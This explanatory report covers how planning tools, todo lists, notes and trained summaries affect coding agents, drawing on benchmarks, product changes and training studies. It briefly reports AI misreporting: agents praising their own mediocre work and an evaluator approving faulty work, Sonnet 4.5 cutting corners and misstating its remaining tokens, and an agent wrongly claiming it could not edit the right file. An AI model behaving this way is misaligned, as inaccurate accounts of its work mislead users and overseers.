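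Zhang and colleagues ran each version three times on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder-30B. The table gives the average number of problems solved out of 500.

| Version | Problems solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 142.3 | |
| Plan only | 148.7 | +6.3 |
| Memory only | 150.7 | +8.3 |
| Plan and memory | 167.3 | +25.0 |

The full system's gain was 25 problems (95% confidence interval 14.3 to 35.7). The separate gains add up to about 14.7 problems, so the full system solved about 10 more (p = 0.011) than their sum would predict.

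In one example, both the full PMCoder system and the basic agent found the cause of a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. A function was missing from one of Django's central files. The basic agent later wrote that it could not change Django's core classes and edited another file instead. PMCoder's agent damaged the correct file while editing it. The harness then prompted it to restore the file and showed it the earlier diagnosis again, and the agent fixed the bug. Across all runs, PMCoder's agents repeated failed commands half as often as the basic agent. They gave up or submitted an empty change in 2.7% of runs, compared with 8.3% for the basic agent.

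Some of the improvement came from better testing. For 185 of the 500 problems, the harness had a script that reproduced the bug, and it ran the script after the agent's edits to check whether the bug was still there. In one pair of runs, PMCoder solved 64 of these problems and the basic agent solved 45. On the 315 problems without a script, PMCoder solved 106 and the basic agent solved 94. The plan and memory still seem to help without the script, but the gain was about 4 percentage points instead of 10.

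The size of the benefit also depends on the model. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved fewer than a third of the problems on its own and had a context window of about 65,000 tokens, so it had plenty of room to improve. In single runs, the gain was 16 problems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 14 with Claude Haiku 4.5. PMCoder also did little for the hardest bugs, solving two of the 45 that would take a person more than an hour, while the basic agent solved none.

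PMCoder is good evidence for a plan and memory that a harness maintains, but weaker evidence for a todo list that the model updates itself, because the model in PMCoder writes the subtasks once and never has to mark them as finished.

### Scratch files against ordinary reasoning

A written aid might also help an agent think. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using formal planning puzzles where a program can check every answer. A puzzle might involve trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, with questions such as which actions are possible now, what happens after an action, or whether a given situation can ever arise.

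The researchers compared three ways of answering. The model either answered directly, reasoned in a trace before answering, or worked in OpenCode, a coding harness, where it kept four scratch files. These files listed situations still to explore, situations already visited, dead ends, and candidate answers.

Scratch files did not beat ordinary reasoning for seven of the eight models with a working scratch-file set-up. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest models at 27 billion parameters, answered 47.8% of 800 questions correctly when it responded directly, 62.0% with ordinary reasoning and 53.6% with scratch files. On the hardest quarter of the questions, it got 5.5% right with ordinary reasoning and 1.0% with scratch files.

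In one failed run that used the files, the model had to find an action that could never become possible, which required knowing which locations were airports. It correctly noted that planes fly only between airports but wrongly assumed that one airport was an ordinary location. It wrote a reminder to check whether any other location could be an airport, then answered without checking. Huang and colleagues suggest that maintaining the files may be a burden for models of this size.

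The researchers also tested whether the models' activations contained information missing from their answers. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from a language model's activations whether a proposed answer was valid, then asked the language model to judge the same answer. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

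In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model's judgement was wrong, and in another 18% both were wrong. The gap was largest for questions about what happens after an action, where the probe was right in 88% of cases and only the probe was right in 45%. The researchers call the cases where only the probe was right externalisation failures, because useful information seems to be present in the network but missing from the output.

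The probe result suggests that a model's written text can leave out information the network has computed, and asking the model to write more may not bring that information out. The result doesn't prove that the models knew the right answers. Researchers train a probe on examples with known answers, so it may combine pieces of information that the model itself never uses.

Another experiment separated using written information from producing it. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B lists of facts that could become true in a puzzle and asked it whether particular situations were reachable.

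| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No list | 55.4% |
| A partial list | 36.9% |
| A complete, correct list | 70.0% |

Although the model could use a good list, it got only 35.4% right when it had to write a program to create the list, mostly because its programs described the puzzle incorrectly. False lists lowered the score by 22.8 percentage points, about as much as partial lists did, while irrelevant text of the same length made no clear difference.

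The harm from partial lists resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that a plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan. In both cases, the model may have treated an incomplete list or plan as complete. For the migration, this is a reason to write "22 files converted, 18 remaining" in the progress file instead of only naming some of the converted files.

These results help to separate two uses of writing, storing information and working through a problem. Reasoning in ordinary text improved the models' answers. Organising that reasoning into files brought no further improvement for most models, and the probes suggest that some of the relevant information stayed in the activations either way. A complete, correct record did help when someone else supplied it, and a good progress file gives such a record to an agent that starts with an empty context.

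The scratch files had little chance to be useful as storage in these puzzles, because the model could see the whole question and did not need to continue the work in another session. Huang and colleagues also did not test any of the strongest models, which might keep better files or need them less.

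## Why did Claude Code and Codex switch their todo tools off by default?

Anthropic and OpenAI turned off their coding agents' todo tools by default in August 2026, within three weeks of each other. Anthropic says its newer models don't need one. For Codex, the reported reasons are that the tool clashed with other software and wasted effort in runs that nobody watches.

### From reminders every five turns to no list

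Anthropic had already once replaced its todo tool, TodoWrite, with the Task tools. The reminders every five turns had begun to hold stronger models to outdated plans, and subagents needed a list they could share. Shihipar describes the change in *Seeing like an agent* (2026), which Anthropic put on its company blog in April. *Lessons from Building Claude Code* (2026), a set of notes on that account, says it first appeared on 27 February.

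Shihipar compares choosing tools for a model to choosing them for a person with a hard maths problem. Paper is the minimum, a calculator is better for someone who knows its functions, and a computer is best for someone who can program. The right tool depends on the solver's skill, so a developer has to check again with each new model. In his other example, Claude Code used to index a project in advance and give Claude the passages that seemed relevant. Anthropic later gave Claude a search tool, and within a year Claude could follow a trail through several layers of files by itself. Users can still watch Claude search, but when Anthropic took the todo list away, it didn't replace it with another visible record.

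In May 2026, *Claude Code Digest* (2026) was still warning developers that programs written to read the old list would break unless they were updated to follow the new Task tools. On 14 August, Anthropic released version 2.1.233, which by default offers neither TodoWrite nor the Task tools on Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models. Sonnet 5 had been the default model for several kinds of subscription since about the start of July, so many users lost the checklist without changing any setting. They can restore it with an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts.

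According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now keeps the todo tools on by default only for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. They are off for every other model, including any whose name Claude Code doesn't recognise. Anthropic says newer models track multi-step work "without a written todo list", but gives no test results to support this. It advises developers to turn the tools on only if their own software reads the calls, for example to log the agent's activity or display its progress.

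### The shorter system prompt

Anthropic switched off Claude Code's todo tools by default during a wider round of cuts. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison interviewed Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu at a conference. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and future models. Older models still get the full prompt.

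Shihipar said the team had been "over-constraining Claude". Early models needed many examples, but newer ones did better without them because their own ideas were more creative. Prohibitions also caused problems because Claude follows them very strictly and gets confused when a user later asks for the opposite. Wu cited a rule that Claude should always verify changes to a user interface. Checking makes sense for a new page but is excessive for a one-word correction, so the team replaced the rule with an explanation of when running the application helps.

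TodoWrite's description contained several pages of examples and rules, the kind of text the team was cutting. The reminders caused a similar problem, because Claude gave them more weight than intended.

Anthropic was also reducing the number of tools. It had removed Claude Code's special search tools and let the model use ordinary terminal commands instead. Wu said the team kept the file-editing tool because the harness can show each edit to the user and ask for approval. She thought the team could probably remove that tool without harm for people who let the software approve actions automatically. Shihipar believed the Task tools were the last set the team had added. About a month later, Anthropic withdrew them from its newest models.

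### Codex: always on for ten months

The interactive version of Codex originally offered `update_plan`, but `codex exec`, the command for unattended runs, offered it only on request. In October 2025, OpenAI switched the tool on for unattended runs in *Always enable plan tool in exec (#5380)*, then removed the setting for it altogether in *Enable plan tool by default (#5384)*. The second change, dated 21 October in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex code, gave the tool to every session, including code reviews, where OpenAI had previously disabled it on purpose. The programmer mentioned only a manual check in the note on testing.

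OpenAI made Codex's todo tool opt-in on 31 August 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.152.0*, dates the first full release with the change to 1 September. OpenAI also removed its planning instructions from six kinds of prompt, including those for compaction, for subagents and for continuing a long-running goal. As Vaughan describes it, the new default is the same for every model, whereas Claude Code's depends on how recent the model is. OpenAI seems to have decided late, since it was still updating its tests on 30 August for a version with the tool switched on.

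Vaughan gives two reasons in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*. The main one is a conflict with outside task trackers such as Linear and Jira, which many teams connect to Codex. Suppose a team tracks the 40 files of the TypeScript migration in Linear. When the agent finishes a file, it might call `update_plan`, update Linear, or do both, and before long Codex shows 25 finished files while Linear shows 22. The other reason is that in unattended runs, the model uses tool calls and tokens on a plan nobody reads.

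Both reasons come from Vaughan, not OpenAI. As evidence of the conflict, he cites a GitHub request for a way to disable `update_plan`. That request would explain why OpenAI added a switch, but not why it turned the tool off by default. He cites nothing for the cost in unattended runs, though it is a reasonable complaint about a decision OpenAI had made ten months earlier. He recommends turning the tool back on for long interactive sessions without an outside tracker, because the plan helps the model find its place after compaction.

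### Removing a harness piece by piece

Anthropic has published one detailed account of what stronger models can do without. In a 2026 post on harness design, an engineer at Anthropic describes building a harness that turns a request of one to four sentences into a complete application, then taking parts of it away. It had three agents:

- The planner expanded the request into a product specification. The engineer told it to be ambitious about scope and to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would spread into all the later code.
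- The generator wrote the application in "sprints", one feature at a time.
- The evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and failed the sprint if the result fell below a set standard on any of four criteria, such as functionality or code quality.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what to build and how to test it. For one sprint, on a game level editor, they agreed on 27 tests. The engineer separated the two roles because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. In early runs the evaluator found real faults but approved the work anyway, and its judgement became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

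The engineer compared this harness with a single agent, both running Opus 4.5, by asking each for a program for making retro video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the game it produced did not respond to the player's input. The harness's planner turned the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the resulting game worked, though the character could sink into a platform and a high wall blocked one level. The test covered only one request, and the person who had built the harness judged the results. The harness had an independent check and a far larger budget as well as a planner, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the plan.

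The later removals are more informative. Context resets had already been removed because Opus 4.5 no longer rushed to finish as its context filled up. The engineer then tried cutting the harness back drastically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible, so the engineer switched to removing one component at a time.

The engineer removed the sprints after Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic had presented the model as better at planning and at sustaining long tasks, and it was much better at finding information in a long context. When asked to build a music-production program, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator, which now checked the work only at the end, still found gaps, such as audio clips that the user could not move and a record button that did not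 record. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks beyond what the model does reliably alone.

The engineer kept the planner because, without it, the generator built straight from the request and produced an application with fewer features. But the engineer had told the planner to be ambitious, and the request alone contained no such instruction. The planner may therefore have helped more by widening the scope than by organising the work. A todo list can't widen the scope, because it records only what the agent has already decided to do. In the migration, the user has fixed the scope at 40 files, so a planner would probably help less.

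The sprints were the part of this harness most like a todo list, because they divided the job into pieces and kept the agent on one piece at a time. They were unnecessary by the time of Opus 4.6.

### The written plans that stayed

Both companies kept written plans. Claude Code still has plan mode, and Anthropic was still adjusting how the tool handles approved plans in November (Anthropic, 2026). Codex lets the user approve a plan, clear the context and have a new session carry it out. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI improved this in version 0.169.0, also in November, so that the new session receives the full plan and the old one stays open if the handoff fails. Vaughan reports that in the release right after the todo change, OpenAI added an experimental mode in which its servers keep structured notes on earlier turns.

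All of this text is for a reader who doesn't have the whole session in view, such as a user deciding whether to approve the work or an agent starting with an empty context. The todo list was mostly for the model that had just written it.

Differences between versions of Claude Opus help narrow down how a model now keeps track of a long job within one session.

| Model | Keeps earlier reasoning traces by default | Part removed in the harness experiment | Claude Code's system prompt | Todo tools by default |
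|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Yes | Context resets | Full | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | Yes | Sprints | Full | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Not tested | Full | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes | Not tested | 80% shorter | No |

### A plan inside the network

Anthropic's phrase about tracking work without a written list could equally well describe a model that keeps its plan in its activations or one that writes its plan in its reasoning trace.

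The model also can't keep a plan for 40 files only in its activations, because those are useful only while the text that produced them stays in the context. It has to work out repeatedly how far it has got from the text of the session. That may be easy, since the text includes the user's request, the list of files and every edit so far. On this view, the model plans internally, but from a written record that its work produces.

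Wu mentioned a user complaint that fits this view. Users dislike it when Claude announces that it has finished two of five parts and asks whether to continue. In that case the agent has kept count correctly but should not have stopped.

To show that the plan is internal, researchers would have to examine the network or prevent the model from writing. Anthropic reports neither in its documentation, and this explanation has the weakest public evidence of the four.

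### A plan in the reasoning trace or in prose

Ishikawa writes that, without the todo tools, Claude explains its plan in prose and proceeds. Vaughan likewise expects Codex's model to keep reasoning about its tasks in its scratchpad. Neither reports a test of this, but both descriptions fit what Xu and colleagues found with their hypothesis and scratchpad tools.

Reasoning traces have also become a better place to keep a plan, because newer models can still use them after the user sends another message. But the table shows that this can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 already kept its traces and Claude Code still gives it a todo list.

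Two other results suggest that the model may not need to write the list anywhere. The todo list that Hu and colleagues tested helped only a little, even with the models' reasoning switched off. In Ishikawa's single measurement, removing ten todo calls saved about 90 output tokens per call. That is roughly the length of a call, so the model probably didn't write a long plan elsewhere instead.

If the plan did move into the trace, users can no longer read it in the model's own words, as they could in the todo list. They receive at most a summary of the trace.

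### Longer windows and better recall

Restating a plan was meant to help because models overlook things in the middle of a long context. That problem has shrunk, as recent Claude models have much longer context windows and Opus 4.6 was far better than its predecessor at finding information in a long context. The two hours of work without sprints are the best public evidence that these improvements matter in practice, although Anthropic says Opus 4.6 had also become better at planning and debugging.

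Again, the timing doesn't quite fit, because Opus 4.6 still gets the todo tools. Anthropic may prefer not to change how older models work.

Some of Claude Code's recent changes also suggest that repetition is still useful. When the agent reopened a file that had not changed, the harness used to return a short note to that effect, on the assumption that the model could rely on the earlier copy in its context. Anthropic removed the note on 3 November 2026, and the agent now gets the file's contents again. Anthropic gave no reason, but it may have made the change because compaction can delete the earlier copy. A few days before, it had begun summarising conversations of more than 200,000 tokens that users leave idle in its desktop app and code editor extension. So even a model with a million-token window may have to work from a summary, which may omit a step that a todo list would have preserved.

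For Codex, this explanation has little support. OpenAI's change doesn't depend on the model, and Vaughan's reasons for it don't involve memory.

### More cost than benefit

The simplest explanation is that the todo list no longer helped enough to justify leaving it on by default, wherever the plan is now kept. This explanation fits both products and has the most evidence behind it. In the two studies that removed a todo tool and changed nothing else, strong models did about as well without it.

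Saving money is a less convincing motive, because the list raised the cost of Ishikawa's short task but lowered the cost of Fan and colleagues' longer runs for their strongest models. The list also adds little to the cost of a very long run. At Fable 5.2's prices, 20 extra queries to update a list would cost about 40 cents with a 100,000-token context, while building the music program cost $124.

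A todo tool also takes up space in the instructions and gives the model one more option to consider. Anthropic says it sets a high bar for new tools for this reason. OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, is to use shorter prompts and simpler tool descriptions. In some of its internal tests on coding agents, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%. Those figures are for whole prompts, and OpenAI doesn't say how much planning instructions contributed. But when it removed `update_plan`, it also removed text from six kinds of prompt, in line with its own advice.

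The table supports the same conclusion. Among the changes to Opus, only the shorter system prompt arrived with the same model that lost the todo tools. *Compare Versions*, a copy of Claude Code's release notes, shows that Anthropic made the shorter prompt the default when it released Opus 4.8, some time before it withdrew the tools. Both changes look like part of one effort to give less direction to models that work well without it. Better recall, better reasoning or both could still explain why these models need less direction.

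Benchmarks measure how much a todo tool helps the agent, but not how much it helps the user follow the work. In Codex, a plan that the user approves before the work starts still appears on the screen, but without `update_plan` its steps are never ticked off. A user who returns to a migration after two hours sees the plan unchanged, and has to ask the agent or look through the files to find out how much is done.

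## Does training on long tasks teach models to write plans and notes?

Anthropic's newest models no longer get a todo tool by default, but the company reports that they keep better notes than earlier models. Training on long tasks could explain both changes, because it rewards a model for having the right information at the end of a task, regardless of how the model got it.

### When does a note earn reward?

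Suppose the migration outgrows the context window, so the harness clears the session and the agent keeps only what it has written down. The final test run depends on 40 facts, one for each file, such as the file's date format. If each fact has an independent 2% chance of being left out of the notes, the chance that all 40 are there is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. With a 0.1% chance of omission, the figure is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%. These are also the success rates if a missing fact always breaks a test and nothing else goes wrong.

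Reinforcement learning can turn this difference into a habit of taking careful notes. Suppose the model takes careless notes in 100 training runs and careful notes in another 100. About 45 of the careless runs and 96 of the careful ones succeed, so the algorithm reinforces careful note-taking, even though nobody graded the notes.

In practice, the model may still find a fact in its context if the notes omit it. The table assumes that the notes hold each fact with 98% probability, and that the model fails only if a fact is missing from both the notes and the context.

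| Chance of recalling each fact from the context | Success without notes | Success with notes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the harness cleared it) | 0.0% | 44.6% | 44.6 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 92.3% | 90.8 |
| 98% | 44.6% | 98.4% | 53.8 |
| 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.9% | 3.8 |

Notes are most valuable when a model's recall of its context is fairly good but unreliable, and they lose most of their value only when recall is nearly perfect. If the reward argument is right, the habit of writing notes should weaken in models with long context windows and very good recall. It should persist where the harness clears the context or starts a new session, because no model can then recall the earlier context.

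Training can remove an agent's habit of writing plans and notes if the habit hurts its results, but not just because the benefit is small. Training runs usually limit steps or tokens, and an agent that uses its last steps to tidy a progress file may never submit its work.

The algorithm also can't strengthen something the model never does. If the untrained model takes useful notes in one run out of 100,000, there is almost nothing to reward.

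### What Cognition saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that the new model improved Devin's planning performance by 18% and its end-to-end test scores by 12%. But the model managed its own work so differently that Cognition had to rethink the agent's design.

Kellogg's *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), which summarised Cognition's longer post about the rebuild on the same day, reports that the model saved its thoughts and observations to files, and summarised heavily as its context filled up. According to Fortune (2025), it also made quicker decisions near the limit so that it could finish. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, adds that it consistently underestimated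 its remaining tokens, giving a number that was precise but wrong. Cognition began its fix by enabling the version of the model with a one-million-token window.

Training rewards could explain both the notes and the rushing. A training run that reaches its limit before the agent submits anything scores zero, so training would favour saving information and finishing early. This is an inference from how such training works, and Cognition didn't test it. If it is right, training both caused the rushing and later fixed it, since the rushing had largely gone by Opus 4.5.

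### Notes across Claude generations

Anthropic compared the files that two Claude models kept while playing Pokémon, each after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, which mostly recorded what other characters had said, and two of them were almost identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon. It had only reached the game's second town. Claude Opus 4.6 had 10 files, sorted into folders, and had won three gym badges. One file listed lessons from the model's own failures, such as which attack to use before a particular opponent could put its Pokémon to sleep.

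The models differed in what they chose to record, and the better model, Opus 4.6, wrote fewer files than Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 3.7, which came between them, wrote 413. But Opus 4.6 may have written better notes because it played better and so had more worth recording. It had fought gym leaders, while Sonnet 3.5 had hardly left the start of the game.

Anthropic's results with compaction have a similar problem. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, so it gained nothing from being able to continue past its first context window. Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up, so the later models evidently could use the extra room.

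Part of the increase must come from other abilities, though. The comparison is between a Sonnet model and the larger Opus models, and BrowseComp scores depend heavily on the set-up. In another test, Opus 4.6 improved from 45.3% to 61.6% when Anthropic let it filter the output of its own tools. Anthropic concludes that Claude has become better at choosing what to remember, but it hasn't published a test of the same model with and without the training behind this improvement.

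### Models that must write to remember

Researchers can test the reward argument more directly by training a small model in a set-up where it keeps only what it writes.

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer several questions at once by searching. At each turn, the model wrote an "internal state" that combined its reasoning with what it had learned so far. The harness then deleted the earlier turns, so the next turn had to rely on the new state. The reward depended only on whether the final answers were correct.

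Zhou and colleagues trained MEM1 on tasks that combined two questions, and it could then handle tasks that combined sixteen. On the sixteen-question tasks, they report 3.5 times the performance of a model twice its size without this training, with 3.7 times less memory. MEM1 learned to carry facts forward without a specific reward for doing so. Its internal state served as both a note and a reasoning trace, so the result shows that reward can teach a model to remember through its reasoning.

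*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter limit. The model read a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and kept a memory of 1,024 tokens, which it overwrote after each chunk. It then answered a question using only the memory. During training, the documents were about 60,000 tokens long.

The 14-billion-parameter version answered 80.5% of questions correctly for documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.1% for documents of 3.5 million tokens, which required it to rewrite its memory about 700 times. A model of the same size with a nominal window of one million tokens started at 60.2% and fell to zero at 896,000 tokens. At least among models from early 2025, a model with a long window could not necessarily use all of it.

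Neither experiment involved coding, and both removed every alternative to writing. A coding agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a test, so poor notes hurt it less.

### Training summaries on coding tasks

In 2026, several groups applied the same method to coding. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained two open models from the Chinese developer Z.AI on software tasks that could outgrow the context window. When space ran short, the model wrote a summary, then continued from that summary and its own two most recent steps. At the end, one reward for completing the task applied to both the code and the summaries.

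The first experiment tested whether better summaries help a coding agent solve more problems. The agent was always GLM-4.7-Flash, but different models wrote its summaries. On 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 49.0% with the worst summariser, 50.5% with its own summaries and 55.5% with the best summariser.

The next table gives success rates after different kinds of training. All these agents could compact during the test.

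| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Coding tasks without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, but no reward for summaries | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction and reward for summaries | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

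Ordinary training on coding tasks did not reliably prepare a model to work from its own summaries. It raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 47.3% to 52.5% when the agent had a single context window, but with compaction the trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained one. The model apparently has to reach the context limit during training to learn how to keep working beyond it.

GLM-4.5-Air's summaries grew longer and more detailed in training runs where the reward covered them, and became shorter when Li and colleagues left them out of the reward. The model's reasoning per turn also grew in the full version and shrank in the other two. So reinforcement learning can make a model write more or less, depending on what the reward covers and how much room the model has.

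A summary written early in a long run should get less credit than one written just before the end, because more could go wrong after it. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the credit for each piece of text by a factor that shrinks with the number of tokens written afterwards. If the factor shrank by 0.01% per token, a summary followed by 10,000 tokens would get about 37% of the credit. Without this correction, the algorithm treats each summary as though the task ended right after it, and GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

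This method has since left the laboratory. Z.AI used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, trains its Composer models in a similar way. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that each training run can consist of several stretches of work joined by summaries, and that the final reward applies to all of them, including the summaries. This makes the model more likely to write summaries that preserve the right information.

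Cursor compared Composer's trained summarising with an elaborate prompt that ran to thousands of tokens and produced summaries of more than 5,000. Composer needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation and wrote about 1,000 tokens. Compaction lowered its scores half as much as it did with the longer prompt. In one task, making the video game Doom run on an unusual processor, Composer worked for 170 turns and reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a 1,000-token summary of what it had built, which errors it had fixed, what was still broken and what to try next.

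The last part of that summary is a plan. But Cursor's harness also adds the state of the plan and the remaining tasks to the new context, so training gives Composer little reason to keep a complete list of steps. Composer's summaries were short and GLM-4.5-Air's grew longer, which fits a reward that favours useful content regardless of length.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. In internal tests, the model worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours. OpenAI ran its benchmarks with compaction on but reported no results for the same model without this training.

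GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also solved more problems than its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified at the same effort setting, while using 30% fewer reasoning tokens. A model trained to carry information between context windows can therefore also write less while reasoning. It is unclear how much of the carried information is in readable notes, because Codex's compaction keeps an encrypted item that users can't open.

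### Which summary lost the fact?

The final reward shows whether a run succeeded but not why. If the migration fails because the second of three summaries omitted the date format, all three summaries and the code for the 39 files that were fine get the same bad score. The algorithm can find the cause only by comparing many runs.

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, give each summary its own score. During training, the full history is still available, so they can compare what the model does after reading the summary with what it would have done after reading everything. For each token the model writes after the summary, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

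distortion = sum over tokens of KL(probabilities given the summary ‖ probabilities given the full history)

Suppose the agent is choosing a date format. With the full history, it would choose numbers with a probability of 99%. After a summary that mentions the format, the probability is 95%, and the divergence is 0.04. After a summary that leaves it out, the probability is 50%, and the divergence is 1.61. The training multiplies this divergence by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the task reward, so a poor summary lowers the reward even if the migration succeeds. The algorithm also trains the agent's later actions to match what it would have done with the full history.

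With this score, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 4.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 points more of BrowseComp-Plus than with the task reward alone. It also made fewer tool calls. Jiang and colleagues found a larger advantage with a context window of 16,000 tokens than with 32,000, which would be expected if the benefit comes from better summaries.

The method rewards a summary for preserving the agent's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the agent wrongly believes that the sorting test fails at random, a summary that repeats this will score better than one that leaves it out. Only the task reward discourages preserving such mistakes.

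### One small model before and after training

In all of these experiments, the harness required the model to write. Testing whether training strengthens the habit itself means counting the notes a model takes without being required to, before and after training. The closest published comparison is in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-4B on four kinds of long task: repairing software, building machine-learning models, researching questions and making a series of linked purchases.

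The model had a command line and a folder that lasted for the whole task. When its context was nearly full, the harness prompted it to write a continuation file of up to 8,192 bytes. The harness then cleared the session and gave the model only the location of the file, which the model had to open. The model could also keep other notes. The reward came from the task, with no extra points for notes.

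| Task | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Linked purchases | 11.6% | 97.1% |
| Software repair | 10.9% | 26.6% |
| Research questions | 36.7% | 55.5% |
| Machine-learning models | 10.2% | 38.3% |
| Average | 17.4% | 54.4% |

Luo and colleagues also counted the episodes in which the model saved something beyond the compulsory file, read it again later and used it. The share rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. Training on long tasks therefore made this voluntary note-taking more common, though most episodes still didn't include it.

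The notes mattered to the results. When the researchers emptied the trained model's files at the first context replacement, average success dropped by 14.1 points. Replacing the files with notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5 points. When the researchers left the steps that wrote or read notes out of the training signal, the model reached only 21.1%, barely above where it had started.

In the same study, another copy of the model had six memory tools instead of files. It tried them in 53 of 261,941 responses and never saved a piece of information, retrieved it and then used it, so the reward had almost no memory use to reinforce.

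Luo and colleagues measured how improbable each kind of action was under the untrained model. Ordinary file commands were less improbable than the special tools for every purpose they tested. Models are initially trained on text that includes a great deal of code and many shell commands, so the habit of keeping notes in files may start there, with long tasks only bringing it out.

The same group tested a faster way to teach this in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026). A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored every token the small model wrote, including its notes, and training used no task reward. Training made a token more likely if the larger model gave it a higher probability than the small model did. For example, if the small model leaves the date format out of its continuation file and the larger model would have included it, the correction comes at that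 point in the file instead of after the tests fail.

With this method, the small model succeeded in 64.6% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for a version trained on task reward and 45.3% before training. The tasks had changed since the first study, and the version trained on reward had half as many updates as before. The shorter training probably explains part of its lower score, since the practical problem with learning to write notes from a distant reward is that it takes a long time.

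The same untrained model had averaged only 17.4% in the first study. On the linked purchases, which use the same 720 products in both studies, its success rate rose from 11.6% to 77.3% after the researchers revised the reward and the tool's format. Much of its poor performance in the first study may have come from an awkward interface rather than a missing ability.

Deciding when to summarise seems harder to learn from reward alone. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-Coder-30B an action for compacting its own context at any point. The model rarely used the action, even when the prompt included rules for it. The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, watch the agent and replace poor decisions with better ones, and trained the agent on 1,052 of these corrected runs. They followed this with reinforcement learning that rewarded only passing the tests.

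| | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified problems solved | 32.2% | 39.6% |
| Tasks in which the agent chose to compact | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Summaries missing important information | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Summaries without a next step | 8.2% | 2.2% |

The model had solved 30.4% of the problems before this training. Zhang and colleagues found most of the omissions by searching the summaries for keywords, so the omission figures are rough, but their direction agrees with the toy case. Rewarding the finished work made the agent write more often and leave out less, and its summaries were more likely to contain the next step of a plan.

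In one example, after supervised training, the agent wrote a summary that recorded a syntax error but proposed finishing without further changes, and its code failed with that error. After reinforcement learning, the agent's summary for the same task listed the completed edits and proposed checking them before submitting, and the code passed. Supervised training had used good examples to teach the agent what a summary looks like, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the agent based on what it did with the summary.

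These studies all used small or mid-sized open models. No published study has tested a leading model such as Claude or GPT in the same way, and none counts todo lists or plan files. The closest measure is a count of voluntary notes, but the agents in that study had just practised writing a compulsory file in the same folder.

### Does the habit fade when the window is long?

The toy case predicts that notes help little when recall from the context is nearly perfect. The AutoCompact experiment partly tests this, because the agent in the main comparison had a 256,000-token window and never came close to filling it. The agent still solved more problems than the original model.

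To separate the effect of the summaries from that of the training, Zhang and colleagues ran the same trained agent but ignored its requests to compact, so it kept its full history. Without summaries, its solve rate was 19.9 percentage points lower with a spending limit of $0.10 per problem, but only 1.9 points lower with a limit of $4.00.

Most of the benefit in a long window therefore came from using less of the budget at each step. An agent re-reads its context at every step, which uses up its budget, so a short summary lets it take more steps. The toy table leaves out this effect. When the budget was large, writing gave almost no gain, as the table predicts for a model with good recall.

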